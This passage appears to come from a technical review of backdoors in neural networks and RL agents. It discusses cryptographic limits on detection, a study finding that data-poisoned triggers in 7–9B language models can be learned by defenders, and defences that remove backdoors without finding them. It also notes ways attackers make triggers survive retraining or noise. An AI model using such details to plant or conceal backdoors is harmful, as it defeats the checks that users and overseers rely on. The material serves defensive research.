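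With realistic computing power, whether a defence is possible depends on the class of functions. Any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. For small decision trees and uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But Christiano and colleagues also prove that, if certain cryptographic methods for scrambling programs are secure, no efficient defence exists for the class of all programs of reasonable size. Runtime detection can therefore be infeasible too, though under different conditions from those in the 2022 proofs.

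None of these results is about an agent that acts over many steps. The defender in the game sees one answer and doesn't know the right one, whereas a monitor in Pong can observe the paddle missing the ball. Searching for the triggers of Guo and Huang's hard-coded backdoors worked no better than guessing, but PolicyGuard still detected the resulting behaviour, with an average AUROC of about 0.87. A detector that can see the real score can still notice a low return when cryptography hides the trigger, because comparing a number with a threshold takes almost no computing.

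### What poisoned data cannot hide

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, partly proves Goldwasser and colleagues' suspicion about poisoned data. The proof covers an attacker who can teach a network its trigger only through the labels of training examples. If 10,000 examples are enough for the attacker, a defender with 10,000 similar examples can run the same training and obtain a network that recognizes the trigger equally well. The attacker therefore cannot teach the network a rule for recognizing triggers that is too hard for the defender to learn.

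Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret rule decided which lists were triggers. The easier rule depended on one number in a secret position, and the harder one combined all 16 using secret weights. The attacker trained each model to respond to triggers, while the defender trained another copy to identify them. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models with 10,000 triggered examples, where guessing would score 50%.

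| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret combination of all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the harder rule, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly. They had memorized many examples without learning the rule, so the backdoor did not work on new inputs. Keeping the easier rule secret made no difference, because the defender could learn it from examples.

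However, the defender needs examples already labelled as triggered or harmless. A buyer who has never seen the trigger has none, and Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining them is the remaining barrier. He also tried collecting examples with an existing trigger-search method, on backdoors that respond only when every phrase in a set appears. With one or two phrases, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

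The proof extends to poisoned human preferences, such as those Rando and Tramèr studied, but not to edited weights, as in InfrectroRL. The reasoning would probably also apply to a game-playing agent trained on altered rewards, since an attacker who alters rewards also teaches by example, but Kaneko does not prove this. An attacker who adjusts the poison while watching the agent learn might not fit his definition.

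### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can instead treat every model as if it did. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Bharti and colleagues' projection filter applies the same principle by altering every observation, whether or not a trigger is present.

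They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the method picks a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of those two results. The u cancels out, leaving x + y. At most about 45% of such attempts involve a wrong answer, so repeating the process with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the right one. An attacker who had corrupted the answer for one particular x and y would gain nothing, because the program almost never receives that pair.

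Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. For a linear function f, f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u), so a defender can calculate the answer at a suspicious input from the answers at two random ones. The published method chooses these inputs so that each looks like ordinary data, where the model is usually right. They also show how to build a complete clean model when the correct answers follow certain simple yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees. These methods don't require access to the model's parameters or any assumption about how the attacker built it.

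The method requires a known mathematical relationship between the correct answers on different inputs. No such relationship is known for the best actions in Breakout. The right moves in two random game positions don't determine the right move in a third, so the method can't be applied to such agents as it stands.

Two defences in the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors don't depend on this structure. The first is to train the delivered network a little further, but the signature-based backdoor can survive this. The second is to add random noise to each input and combine the network's answers, which can disrupt a trigger if the defender knows how large a change the attacker makes. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a trigger that withstands it.

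A third option is to have the trainer prove that they ran the agreed algorithm correctly, using random numbers that the client supplied or could verify. This would rule out the tampering used to plant backdoors that stay hidden even from a defender who has every weight. The proof takes the trainer considerably more work than the training itself, and it helps only when the client has specified the whole procedure and is paying for computing power rather than expertise. In reinforcement learning, the client would also have to trust the simulator, because a correct proof of training inside a malicious simulator such as Daze would still certify a backdoored policy.
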